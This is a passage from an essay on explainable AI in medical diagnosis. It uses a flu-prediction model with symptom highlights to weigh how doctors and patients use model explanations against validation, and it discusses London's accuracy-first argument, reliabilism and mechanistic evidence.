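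The red label on "no fatigue" has somewhat better support. *Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype* found a likelihood ratio of 2.87 for malaise among Serbian outpatients in the 2022/23 season. In *Implementing Symptom-Based Predictive Models for Early Diagnosis of Pediatric Respiratory Viral Infections*, fatigue was the symptom most strongly associated with flu in children.

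A much larger review also found that single symptoms are weak evidence of flu. *Accuracy of individual signs and symptoms and case definitions* (Thompson, Ebell and colleagues, 2025) combined 67 studies, and only the doctor's overall clinical impression had a positive likelihood ratio above 2. The absence of a symptom was sometimes more useful, with a likelihood ratio of 0.30 for having no fever and, in adults, 0.28 for having no cough.

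The model in the picture never received these two symptoms. Suppose its flu predictions are right 80% of the time, and the doctor finds that today's patient has had no fever. If fever is roughly independent of the inputs the model did use, the doctor's confidence in a flu prediction falls from 80% to about 55%. That is a much larger change than a plausible highlight would produce in either column of the first table.

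### What a swab adds

A rapid molecular test detects the virus's genetic material in a nose or throat swab and gives a result within about two hours. Liu and Yu pooled 20 studies of such tests. For influenza A, a positive result had a likelihood ratio of 75.8 and a negative result 0.030. If a patient's chance of flu is 30% before the test, it rises to about 97% after a positive result and falls to about 1% after a negative one. For the 84-year-old man, whose chance had fallen to 19%, it would be about 95% after a positive result and under 1% after a negative one.

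The tests may perform somewhat worse in practice, because seven of the 20 studies had a high risk of bias in how they selected patients, and only five tested patients near the bedside. *Point-of-care diagnostic tests for influenza in the emergency department* used an earlier estimate, in which molecular tests detected 87.4% of influenza A cases in adults and gave false positives in fewer than 4% of people without it. Even with those figures, a positive result is more than 20 times as likely in an adult with influenza A as in one without it.

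A negative result is less reliable when it comes from an older antigen test, which detects viral proteins. According to *How to identify respiratory pathogens in primary health care*, these tests detect 69% of flu cases on average, but some detect only 25–50% in daily practice. A positive result is still strong evidence of flu, because false positives are rare.

Any of these tests gives the doctor a new fact about the patient, whereas the highlight shows how a model weighed facts the doctor already had.

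### When the probability is high enough to treat

Doctors often treat before they are certain. The treatment threshold is the probability of disease above which treating is better than waiting. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the classic formula, which Pauker and Kassirer devised for cases where no further test is available:

$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

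B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. The threshold is 20% if the benefit is four times the harm, and 50% if they are equal.

When a test is available, there are two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor neither tests nor treats below the lower one, gathers more information between the two, and treats straight away above the upper one. *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza* (Cai, Ebell and colleagues, 2022) estimated both thresholds from the choices of 202 US clinicians, who read descriptions of a 35-year-old woman consulting them remotely. The clinicians wanted to examine her in person once they put the probability of flu above about 24%, and they were ready to treat above about 63%.

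A clinician with these thresholds would already treat at a prediction of 80%. A plausible highlight might raise confidence to 82% or 90%, but the patient would get the same prescription. The weaker highlight, which raises 80% to 82%, would change the decision only for predictions that started between about 60% and 63%.

The threshold also depends on the patient. *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* (Hanula, Bortolussi-Courval and colleagues, 2023) pooled 15 trials with 6,166 patients and found no reduction in hospital admissions from the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The result for high-risk patients was similar but imprecise. The threshold is higher when the benefit is smaller, and a healthy adult at home may have little to gain from treatment even if the prediction is right.

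The threshold is probably much lower for the 84-year-old man. Eskin and Levy describe a cost-effectiveness study of unvaccinated patients over 65, in which treating everyone was preferable to testing first once the probability of flu passed 14%. On that basis, his 19% probability of flu would justify an antiviral, even though he probably doesn't have flu. But it is far too low to justify no longer looking for bacterial pneumonia. The two decisions have different thresholds, so a doctor could reasonably act on the prediction for one and ignore it for the other.

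### When the highlight looks wrong

An implausible highlight is often more informative than a plausible one. In the first table, it lowers confidence from 80% to 57% in one column and to 25% in the other. Both figures fall between the two thresholds that Cai and colleagues found, so a clinician who had been ready to treat would want more information.

Such highlights are also uncommon, at 7% of predictions in the first column and 16% in the second. Confidence has to average 80% across all patients, so a rare finding can lower it much more than a common one can raise it.

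A strange highlight doesn't prove that the prediction is wrong. In the first column, 40 of the 70 predictions with implausible highlights are right. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI*, a blog post from a British research group, shows a brain scan that a model classified as cancerous while relying on the patient's eyeball and ignoring the tumour. A doctor would be right to distrust that model, even though its diagnosis was correct.

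Sometimes a highlight looks odd only because of what the doctor expects. Carriero and colleagues simulated hospital patients in whom older age raised the risk of kidney disease, yet their model treated older age as evidence against the disease. Older age and kidney disease both made admission more likely, so younger patients in the hospital were more likely than older ones to have the disease. The model had correctly learned this pattern among hospital patients and could keep predicting well in similar hospitals. Similarly, a flu model that showed sneezing in red for the 84-year-old man might look mistaken to his doctor, but it would match the findings of Call and colleagues.

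### Mistaking an association for a cause

Even a correct prediction with a faithful highlight can mislead a doctor who reads the highlight as showing cause and effect. CHAI gives the example of a model that warns of sepsis, with low blood pressure as the leading factor. The highlight shows only that the blood pressure reading raised the model's output, but a doctor may naturally conclude that sepsis made the patient's blood pressure drop, which may or may not be true.

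The mistake becomes dangerous when it guides treatment. In the simulation by Carriero and colleagues, an insulin prescription was more strongly associated with kidney disease than the other three inputs were. Diabetes caused both the disease and the prescriptions, but the model had no data on who had diabetes. Stopping insulin would not have protected anyone's kidneys and would probably have harmed the patients. Carriero and colleagues add that a fully transparent model carries the same risk, because it also learns associations.

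Flu symptoms are effects of the infection. Suppose the patient in the earlier worked example takes a painkiller and the headache goes away. The model's probability of flu falls from 75% to 30%, even though the infection hasn't changed.

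## Why are doctors said to need a model's reasons?

Researchers wanted diagnostic software to give reasons more than thirty years before LIME. Some of their arguments concern whether a particular prediction is right. Others concern what a doctor owes a patient, or how a hospital keeps control of software it runs on thousands of people. These concerns require different kinds of reasons, and a list of highlighted symptoms addresses some concerns much better than others.

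### Justifying advice to a colleague

In the 1970s, researchers at MIT built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The drug's effective dose is close to its poisonous one, and some patients are much more sensitive than others, so doctors had good reason to question the program's figures. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) compares such a program with a human consultant. A physician may ask a specialist whether they considered a particular finding, and expects an answer based on sound medical principles. Swartout concludes that most physicians will not accept a program that only collects data and returns an answer.

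In 1979 Swartout asked medical students and fellows to run the program and say their questions aloud, in informal trials that he never formally analysed. Some questions were about method, such as how the program calculated its target for the amount of drug in the body. Others asked for a justification. One user asked why the program recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis.

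A program can answer a question about method by translating its own code into English, but it can't answer the question about surgery that way, because the code can run without including the medical fact that justifies it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. His solution was to have another program write the dosing program from a store of medical facts and general principles of treatment, and record how it had used them.

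Highlighting a symptom shows that the model used it to reach a diagnosis, but doesn't justify using it. That justification is harder to supply now than it was in 1983. The Digitalis Advisor's designers knew why surgery mattered but left that knowledge out of the code. When a model learns from past cases, nobody decides that a headache should count, so there is no designer's reason to recover. The doctor has to supply the justification, although the consultant was supposed to provide it.

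### Catching errors and adding missing facts

Swartout also argues that explanations help users catch mistakes. Rules of thumb that work for most patients can fail in unusual ones, and a user who sees the reasoning may notice that a program is working outside its competence. *Healthcare AI, explainability, and the human-machine relationship* (Giorgetti, Contissa and Basile, 2025) says that doctors who cannot follow an output may have to accept it whole or ignore it. They then lose the chance to combine it with things a machine may miss, such as a smell or the texture of the patient's skin.

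Highlighting the inputs behind a diagnosis helps a doctor judge the model's reasons fairly well, at least when those inputs are symptoms. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, point out that entries in a patient's record have clear meanings. If an explanation singles out body mass index and glucose, a clinician can consider whether they make sense as reasons. A highlighted region of a scan is harder to judge, because the doctor may see a kidney there but cannot know whether the model responded to the kidney or to something else in the same area.

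Suppose the patient in the earlier example has had migraines for twenty years, and the doctor puts today's headache down to them. The green highlight on "headache" is useful because it shows that the prediction depends on a symptom with another explanation. The doctor will then want to know what the model would predict without the headache. Subtracting the headache's displayed weight of 0.30 from the prediction of 0.75 leaves 0.45, but the model actually predicts 0.30, because sneezing and headache raise the prediction more together than they do separately. Running the model again without the headache gives the right figure and requires no attribution method.

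A doctor who wants to adjust a model's diagnosis for a fact, such as a fever, needs to know whether it was already one of the model's inputs, to avoid counting it twice. A list of the inputs would show this, and the same list would work for every patient.

### Answering for the decision

Doctors are responsible for the treatment they give, so they should be able to explain it. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care*, a 2026 review, says that human oversight is effective only if clinicians can understand how a system reaches its output. Giorgetti and colleagues connect this with evidence-based medicine, in which doctors base decisions on the best available research. They argue that without explainability, nobody can verify that a decision rests on a correct reading of the guidelines and literature. They add that doctors might worry less about liability if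 they could check which studies an output was based on.

There may be no studies to check, because a flu model that learned from past patients did not use the literature, and LIME cannot produce a citation for it. Suppose the doctor gives the 84-year-old man an antiviral and a colleague later asks why. "The program counted his sneezing and headache" would be a poor answer, especially as sneezing may be evidence against flu at his age. The doctor could give a better answer without seeing the highlight: the man's 19% chance of flu, the low threshold for treating someone like him, and the swab sent to the laboratory.

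The colleague might also ask why the doctor consulted the program at all. To answer, the doctor would need evidence of how well the program has performed on similar patients, which a highlight does not contain either.

### Consent and the patient's own values

Patients need information they can understand before they can choose a treatment. Giorgetti and colleagues argue that a doctor who struggles to understand a model's output will also struggle to explain it, making it harder for doctor and patient to reach a decision that fits the patient's values. They concede that patients have always known less medicine than their doctors, but think opaque software makes the problem worse. The philosopher Chan likewise argues that doctors' use of black-box algorithms would compromise proper patient care.

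Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, consider what patients are likely to ask. Following the philosopher Passmore, they hold that a good explanation depends on what the person asking already knows and finds puzzling. For example, an adult who asks why Jones died learns nothing from the reply that all men are mortal. A patient might reasonably ask why the doctor thinks it is flu, what else the doctor considered, whether the doctor followed the program's advice, and how good the program is. Ploug and Holm argue that current explanation methods, including LIME, don't adequately answer many such questions.

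Part of their complaint is that these methods describe how a system classifies patients in general, not why it reached a particular result. That is unfair to LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues designed to explain single predictions. But another part of the complaint does apply to the flu picture, which shows evidence for and against flu but doesn't include any other illness. A doctor normally compares several possible diagnoses and chooses the one that best explains the signs, so they can say why this is flu and not a cold.

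A patient's consent requires more than a diagnosis with reasons. To decide about an antiviral, the 84-year-old man needs to know how likely he is to have flu, what the drug could do for him, what side effects it has, and what he would risk by waiting for the swab result. The colours don't give him any of this information. He may also dislike taking yet another medicine more than he values a small chance of benefit.

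Occasionally the same fact can explain both the prediction and the disease. Ploug and Holm give the example of a patient who asks why he has lung cancer. They say that "Probably because you have 60 pack-years of smoking" is a perfectly good answer (one pack-year is a packet a day for a year). A model might also highlight smoking, but the answer satisfies the patient because smoking causes lung cancer, which the doctor knows from medical research, not from the highlight.

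### Contesting the result

Some questions that sound like requests for an explanation are challenges. In one of Ploug and Holm's examples, a patient is surprised by the diagnosis because a neighbour with the same symptoms got a different one. Other patients might ask whether the program is racially biased, whether its developers have a conflict of interest, or whether anyone has tested it on people like them.

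A highlight can help a patient challenge a mistake in the record. If an exhausted patient sees "no fatigue" on the screen, he can object, and the doctor can correct the entry and run the model again. In the worked example, the correction would raise the probability of flu from 0.75 to 0.85. The other challenges concern how the developers built and tested the model, and one patient's symptoms contain almost no evidence about that.

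### When a less accurate model might help patients more

A hospital may have to choose between a model that is easier to understand and one that is more accurate. The philosopher Alex London argues, based on how medicine is already practiced, that it should choose the more accurate one. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard reply that patients benefit from a model only through what doctors do with its output. They point to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even when following it would produce better results. Experts are particularly prone to it, as are people who have seen the program make a mistake or who find it opaque.

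Invented figures show how the argument could work. Suppose doctors alone diagnose 70% of patients correctly, and are as likely to follow a model when it is wrong as when it is right. If a black box diagnoses 90% correctly but doctors follow it only half the time, 80% of patients get the correct diagnosis. If an interpretable model diagnoses 85% correctly and doctors follow it nine times out of ten, 83.5% do. The black box would do better than the interpretable model if doctors followed it in more than about two-thirds of cases. The argument therefore depends on how much less willing doctors are to follow a model because it is opaque, which only research on doctors can establish. Hatherley and his co-authors suitably limit their claim to saying that the less accurate model may do more good in some cases, and that hospitals shouldn't assume the more accurate one always will.

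The argument supports interpretable models much more than it supports highlights. Hatherley and his co-authors are sceptical of post hoc explanations. They say that even if a highlight on a breast scan marked features that seemed relevant, it would give a physician little reason to accept the result, particularly a physician who disagreed with it. If highlights make doctors more willing to follow a model, then even unfaithful highlights could reduce algorithm aversion, and doctors might follow more of the model's wrong predictions too.

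Giving up accuracy may be unnecessary anyway. Rudin's rearrest rules are one example. Another is a stroke model, cited by Cinà and colleagues, that matched the most accurate algorithms and was as easy to read as an ordinary clinical score.

### Keeping control of a validated model

Cinà and colleagues agree that explanations cannot replace rigorous testing, but they argue that testing alone cannot prevent a loss of human control. Hospitals can adopt a model widely and very quickly, and it may treat some groups of patients unfairly, become unreliable when the incoming data change, or rely on chance associations. Doctors who see its reasons for individual patients may notice such a problem and report it. Explanations could also save money before a clinical trial, because developers could discard a medically implausible model without testing it on patients.

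Cinà and colleagues reject the comparison between black-box models and drugs that work for unknown reasons. They prefer to compare AI with a radiography machine, which only specialists may operate, because its users need to control how it can fail.

Highlights could provide some of this control. Suppose a hospital changes its admission form, and the software starts recording "no fatigue" whenever a nurse skips the question. A doctor who keeps seeing "no fatigue" in red for exhausted patients might realise that something is wrong. But each doctor sees only a few of the patients, and if the error made the model's predictions worse, a routine comparison with swab results could also reveal it. The radiography comparison gives highlights only limited support, because operators learn how the machine works and when it fails but don't receive a separate reason for each image. Cinà and colleagues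 don't propose a strict requirement, since the methods may not be mature enough. They suggest that guidelines could let developers choose a technique and ask them to defend the choice.

### What exactly won't the doctor accept?

The title of Lipton's *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) comes from a typical complaint among machine-learning researchers that they can't simply tell a doctor a neural network has found cancer. Lipton objects that few of them have asked doctors what exactly they won't accept, what they want instead, and whether any method could provide it. Some demands can't be met by any explanation. If people insist that whatever decides on loans must understand what a loan is, explaining a model that has only learned patterns in past loans will not satisfy them. Similarly, adding colours to the flu model will not satisfy a doctor who wants a diagnosis from something that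 understands infection.

Lipton also criticises those who dismiss the demand for a model's reasons because people cannot explain their own decisions. People may lie or leave things out, he replies, but they can explain what they do by referring to how the world works, and even the sceptics keep asking others for their reasons. He observes that a simple linear formula and a human expert are interpretable in nearly opposite senses. Anyone can inspect the formula, but it doesn't show what causes what, whereas the expert can talk about causes even though nobody can inspect their brain in the same way. Swartout's physician and Ploug and Holm's patients mostly want the kind of explanation an expert can give, but LIME produces a formula.

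Lipton notes that people also call for explanations in lending and criminal justice. A defendant wants to know why a judge considers him dangerous, and a rejected borrower may want to contest the decision. But a doctor can often check a diagnosis soon afterwards, for instance with a swab, whereas a judge who keeps a defendant in custody never learns whether he would have offended if released. Doctors and patients also usually want the same outcome, so patients have less need of reasons to protect themselves from the person making the decision. And a rejected borrower may learn from the reasons what to change, such as a large debt, whereas getting rid of a patient's headache doesn't cure the flu.

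### What clinicians and patients say they want

By late 2024, about 66% of physicians used some form of machine learning in practice, according to an American Medical Association survey cited in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026). Doctors still say they want explanations, though. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026), 88% of the 33 physicians surveyed agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. The physicians gave the best ratings to a box drawn on the image together with a written report. But half of them also trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations, so their wish for explanations is weak evidence that explanations protect patients.

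Highlights are popular when clinicians compare them with other explanations. Brown and colleagues showed 39 nurses and physicians five synthetic patients whom a model had classed as likely to die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each patient came with three explanations. One, like a highlight, scored how much each measurement contributed to the prediction. A counterfactual showed what would have to change for the model to give a lower risk, and a rule listed conditions that were enough for the prediction. On a scale from −2 to +2, participants' average agreement that the explanation had increased their trust was 0.54 for contributions, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. Contributions also scored highest for understanding, and 30 of the 39 participants preferred to see only the few most important ones.

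These results mostly describe how the clinicians felt. The researchers also chose high-risk cases, altered some values to raise the risk further, and had an expert confirm that the patients looked high-risk. More trust was therefore reasonable in every case, and the study could not show whether the same display would also make clinicians trust a bad prediction.

Explanation ranks below some other factors in making a tool trustworthy. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and collected 41 questionnaires. Clinical validation and algorithmic bias ranked above explainability as factors in trust, although the professionals consistently asked for explanations too. For *I don't think people are ready to trust these algorithms*, Hallowell, Badger and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 people, many of them clinical geneticists, about software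 that helps diagnose rare diseases from photographs of faces. The interviewees based trust on the software's reliability and accuracy, and on the people who build and use it.

Hallowell and colleagues also discuss an earlier survey in which physicians were more willing to follow a risk calculator for blood clots in the lung if they understood its output and could explain it to patients. They are rightly cautious about this result, because the survey gave the physicians so little information about the patient that they had hardly any basis for disagreeing with the calculator.

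How much explanation clinicians want also depends on the task. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* reports interviews with 14 Australian critical-care clinicians. One nurse saw less need for a complex explanation of a bed allocation than of a pneumonia diagnosis that might be confused with chronic lung disease. Another nurse thought junior staff needed explanations more than senior staff did. A senior doctor preferred one kind of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", which makes the explanation plausible but doesn't show that it is faithful. Another said they would reconsider if the explanation was plausible.

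Patients may want a different kind of explanation than doctors do. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a news report, describes a study in which physicians and people standing in for patients responded to clinical scenarios. Both groups valued explanations of causes and mechanisms, but the patient group was significantly more satisfied than the physicians with counterfactual explanations. For flu, a causal explanation would describe how the virus produces the patient's symptoms, which a highlight can't do.

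Dutch interviews suggest that many clinicians have more practical concerns. Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts. The experts emphasised technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to use and act on an output within their existing work. The clinicians largely left trust and accountability to their institutions, yet reported little legal or organisational support for handling an uncertain or mistaken output. A doctor in their position would want to know what to do for the 84-year-old man when the model predicts flu, and whom to tell if his swab comes back negative.

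## What counts as adequate justification in medicine?

Swartout's physicians expected a consultant to justify advice with sound medical principles. In 2019 Alex London argued that medicine itself often can't meet that standard, and that doctors may rightly act without an explanation when careful tests show that something works. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, credits London with first stating this view, which has become increasingly influential in the philosophy of medical AI.

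### London's argument

London begins with structural engineering, a field where experts can explain what they do. An engineer knows how materials and loads affect a bridge, and can calculate whether a design will stand before anyone builds it. Her explanation is good evidence that the design will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter.

Medical knowledge of causes is much patchier. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without a settled account of why it helps. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* adds that many clinicians use paracetamol and MRI scanners without fully understanding them. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* cites estimates that up to two-thirds of patients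 get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms.

Doctors' own judgment is partly a black box too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses often goes beyond what any trial has tested, and may be unable to say exactly how she weighed these factors. Another equally qualified doctor might reach a different conclusion from the same facts.

London then argues that plausible theories have a poor record. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach the last stage of trials fail there. Doctors treated patients on the basis of some theories before anyone had properly tested them. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning. Oncologists gave women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy, followed by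 a transplant of their own bone marrow, because of a mistaken theory of how the drugs worked.

London concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, tested results justify a decision better than an explanation does. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can follow it will miss some diagnoses the other model would have made, so it needs evidence of a benefit that makes up for the missed diagnoses. London doesn't think a high score on old records is enough. He wants regulators to limit each model to the tasks on which researchers have tested it, and he wants trials that compare it with ordinary care and measure what happens to patients.

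### Two theories that failed in trials

The radical mastectomy removes the breast, the chest muscles under it and the lymph nodes in the armpit. It was the standard operation for breast cancer for much of the twentieth century. *Twenty-five-year follow-up of a randomized trial* (2002) reports on a trial, begun in 1971, of 1,079 women with no detectable cancer in their armpit nodes. Some had the radical operation, while others had only the breast removed, either with radiation afterwards or with surgery on the nodes if it later became necessary.

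According to AuntMinnie's *Mastectomy survival not enhanced by choosing radiation therapy over radical surgery*, an estimated 19% of the radical surgery group were alive and free of disease after 25 years, against 13% of those who had the smaller operation and radiation. The difference was not statistically significant. Zepf, in *Tips from Other Journals*, reports that the radical operation had no overall advantage in relapse or survival. Surgeons had removed muscle and lymph nodes from generations of women, and the trial showed no significant benefit from doing so.

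London's other main example is the Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial. Beta carotene is a plant pigment that the body turns into vitamin A, and people with more of it in their blood had lower rates of lung cancer. Researchers gave beta carotene and vitamin A, or a placebo, to 18,314 smokers, former smokers and workers exposed to asbestos. They stopped the trial 21 months early. Over an average of four years, lung cancer was 28% more common in the group taking the supplements. The American College of Cardiology's *The Beta Carotene and Retinol Efficacy Trial* (2010) puts their risk of death from any cause 17% higher (95% confidence interval 3% to 33%) and their risk of death from lung cancer 46% higher (7% to 100%).

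Both cases support London's claim about treatments. The reasons had convinced specialists, and only randomised trials showed that those reasons were wrong. The beta carotene trial, like the earlier insulin example, also shows the danger of treating an association as a cause. A model could have used low beta carotene to predict who was likely to develop lung cancer, but its accuracy would not have been a reason to prescribe the pills. London adds that readable models can make this mistake more tempting.

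The examples also differ from the flu example because theories about breast cancer were claims about disease, whereas a highlight is a claim about a model. The failure of radical mastectomy shows that a whole profession can accept reasons for decades that are wrong, so a doctor's approval of a highlight is a poor substitute for testing. It doesn't show that highlights mislead doctors.

### Reliabilism

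London's view resembles reliabilism, a general theory of justified belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that produces mostly true beliefs. A person who sees a tree in good light is justified in believing it is there, even if she knows nothing about how vision works. Wishful thinking doesn't justify a belief, even if the belief turns out to be true. If a model's flu predictions are mostly correct, a doctor who believes one of them could be justified in the same way as the person looking at the tree.

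A well-known objection concerns an imaginary man called Norman, who has a perfectly reliable power of clairvoyance but no evidence that he has it. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York, yet most people would say he is not justified in believing it. A doctor using an accurate flu model that nobody has tested is in much the same position. In practice, then, the doctor needs both a reliable model and evidence that it is reliable.

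That evidence has to come from outside the model. In another example from the same literature, Roxanne believes whatever her car's fuel gauge shows. Each time it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and that the gauge was right again, and after many readings she decides that the gauge is very accurate. Hospitals could easily make the same mistake. If doctors record "influenza" because the model predicted it, and the hospital later checks the predictions against those records, the model will appear excellent. The hospital can avoid this by checking the predictions against swab results, which don't depend on the model.

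Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply the theory to medical AI under the name computational reliabilism. They take four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations:

- Developers have compared the system's output with known solutions and with experimental data.
- Its results hold up when the assumptions behind it change.
- It, and the methods used to build it, have a record of working in practice.
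- Experts in the field have examined and endorsed it.

Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. If it meets these conditions, they say, medical staff are justified in believing that a dose is right even if they cannot follow the calculation.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that an explanation program only moves the problem rather than solving it. A doctor who couldn't see inside the model now has a heat map or a list of weights, and still needs a reason to believe that it represents the model correctly. This is slightly unfair to LIME, because anybody can read its short formula, but only testing can show whether that formula matches the model. So a doctor who relies on a highlight should also be relying on a tested process.

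Durán and Jongsma's theory has two weak points. Under its formal definition, a reliable system is more likely to give trustworthy results than an unreliable one that succeeds by luck. Grote objects that this sets no useful minimum, since a model could qualify by being slightly better than a bad predecessor. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that Durán and Jongsma first say reliability doesn't require transparency and later call transparency necessary. The first statement fits the rest of Durán and Jongsma's argument much better.

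### Validation as the more direct route

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*. They argue that, for decisions about individual patients, current explanation methods are unlikely to make health workers trust AI, show how it reaches decisions or reduce bias, as people hope they will. They instead recommend thorough internal and external validation, and advise against requiring explanations for clinical use. Internal validation tests a model on patients held back from its training data, and external validation tests it on patients from other places or times.

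"The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care" calls validation "a more direct means" to the goals explanations are supposed to serve, and for some of those goals this is clearly right. A hospital can check whether flu predictions are correct by comparing them with swab results, and whether the model fails older patients by counting the errors among them. Highlighting the symptoms behind a prediction gives only indirect evidence on either question, because it relies on a doctor's opinion of the model's reasons.

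The position is narrower than the title suggests, because it concerns current methods and leaves room for better ones. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations can help people who audit a model for flaws and bias. She argued that doctors instead need to know when the model is likely to be wrong, for instance because its training data included few patients like theirs.

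*Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* (Starke, Gille and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that physicians don't necessarily mind a missing explanation if developers have properly validated the system and supplied other detailed information about it. Cinà and colleagues would still worry that a model can become unreliable after testing.

### Does accuracy carry over as a drug's effect does?

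Grote's main objection to London is that test results transfer less reliably for models than for drugs. If a trial includes all the relevant groups of patients, doctors can often expect the drug to have a similar effect elsewhere. But a model may fail in another hospital in the same city because that hospital has different patients, uses different cameras or labels its data differently. Grote cites a program for detecting diabetic eye disease that had outperformed specialists during development. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images it couldn't grade.

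The share of a model's flu predictions that are right depends on how common flu is among the patients it sees. Suppose a model detects 80% of flu cases and wrongly predicts flu in 10% of patients without it. At the height of the season, when one patient in three has flu, 80% of its flu predictions are right. When only one patient in twenty has flu, about 30% are right, even though the same model would give each patient the same highlight at either time.

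A doctor can correct for this shift, as for a swab, by allowing for how common flu is. A change in the 80% or the 10%, which could follow from a new admission form or a new strain of virus, is harder to correct for. Véliz and colleagues describe a hypothetical cancer model that has learned to treat living near a toxic factory as a sign of severe disease. After five years the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the model may keep overestimating how serious these patients' cancers are, which can lead to surgery they don't need. They add that aspirin works the same way from year to year, whereas many models change as they receive new data.

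The difference between drugs and diagnostic models is one of degree. Grote notes that philosophers of science dispute how far drug trial results carry over to other settings, and a drug's benefit also depends on how ill the patients already are. Still, he is right that a flu model needs a local test more than an antiviral does, because the model, unlike the drug, depends on how nurses ask about fatigue and record the answers.

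This objection gives little support to highlights, though. Grote himself says that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work well on new patients. He thinks heat maps can expose glaring faults but can't show how the whole model works, and he prefers models designed from the start to be interpretable. His argument most directly supports retesting a model wherever a hospital wants to use it, which London also recommends.

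Doctors may not know exactly how lithium works, but they know which illnesses it treats, what blood level is safe, which organs it can damage and which other drugs are dangerous with it. Someone who defends a black-box model as no worse than lithium should be able to say which patients the model suits, what mistakes it makes and in what conditions it stops working. London accepts the comparison on these terms, and wants each model to have stated uses, as a drug has indications. Many thousands of accurate predictions aren't enough to establish a model's uses and failures unless somebody has also studied the inaccurate ones.

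### Average accuracy and this patient

Grote also argues that a model's overall performance may not show whether it is reliable in a particular case, just as a treatment's average effect doesn't show what is best for one person. The invented figures below are for 1,000 flu predictions, of which 90% are right.

| Patients | Flu predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 900 | 837 (93%) |
| 65 and over | 100 | 63 (63%) |
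| 65 and over without fever | 20 | 8 (40%) |

An 84-year-old man without fever belongs to the whole thousand, to the hundred older patients, and to the twenty of those hundred without fever, so his doctor could quote 90%, 63% or 40%.

Philosophers call this the generality problem for reliabilism. People can describe the process that produces a belief broadly or narrowly, and each description has its own success rate. In medicine, the narrowest group usually resembles the patient most but contains the fewest cases. With eight correct predictions out of twenty, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. If the doctor narrows the group further, to men of 84 with no fever and a history of migraine, it may contain no cases.

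Adding an explanation doesn't remove the difficulty. A doctor who rejects a prediction because its reasons look wrong is relying on her own record of judging such reasons, and that record also varies with the kind of patient. Some reliabilists reply more generally that every reasonable theory of justification faces some version of the problem. The practical answer is to use the narrowest group with enough cases to give a useful figure, and then adjust for facts about the patient that the grouping doesn't account for.

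### What knowledge of mechanisms adds

Many philosophers of medicine think explanations still matter once trial results are in, although London's argument can leave the impression that they contribute little. In 2007, Federica Russo and Jon Williamson proposed what is now called the Russo-Williamson thesis, that establishing a causal claim in medicine normally requires showing both that the cause and effect are correlated, after allowing for other factors, and that some mechanism connects them. Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, stresses that researchers need to establish only that a mechanism exists, not its details.

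The thesis conflicts with the usual practice of evidence-based medicine, which ranks randomised trials near the top and reasoning from mechanisms at the bottom. Williamson defends it with a deliberately absurd trial from 2001. The researcher arranged prayers for people who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections four to ten years earlier, and found that those prayed for had stayed for less time. Hardly anybody concludes that the prayers worked, and knowledge of mechanisms rightly outweighs the trial here, because no known mechanism could carry an effect back in time.

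Williamson's more serious example concerns newborn babies whose immature lungs can't supply enough oxygen. A machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body appeared to raise survival from about 20% to about 80%, and doctors understood very well how it worked. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Williamson thinks the trials were arguably unnecessary. If he is right, giving explanations too little weight can harm patients, just as giving them too much can.

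Jeremy Howick, a critic of the thesis, replies that doctors accepted aspirin, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation without knowing their mechanisms. Williamson answers that good clinical studies can show that some mechanism exists by ruling out chance, bias and the other explanations of a correlation. He admits that studies rarely do this on their own. Donald Gillies proposes a weaker thesis, that the mechanism need only be plausible. He argues that researchers had established by 1976 that smoking causes lung cancer, although the mechanism was still unconfirmed. Both versions of the thesis give mechanisms a role, and both are compatible with London's example of aspirin.

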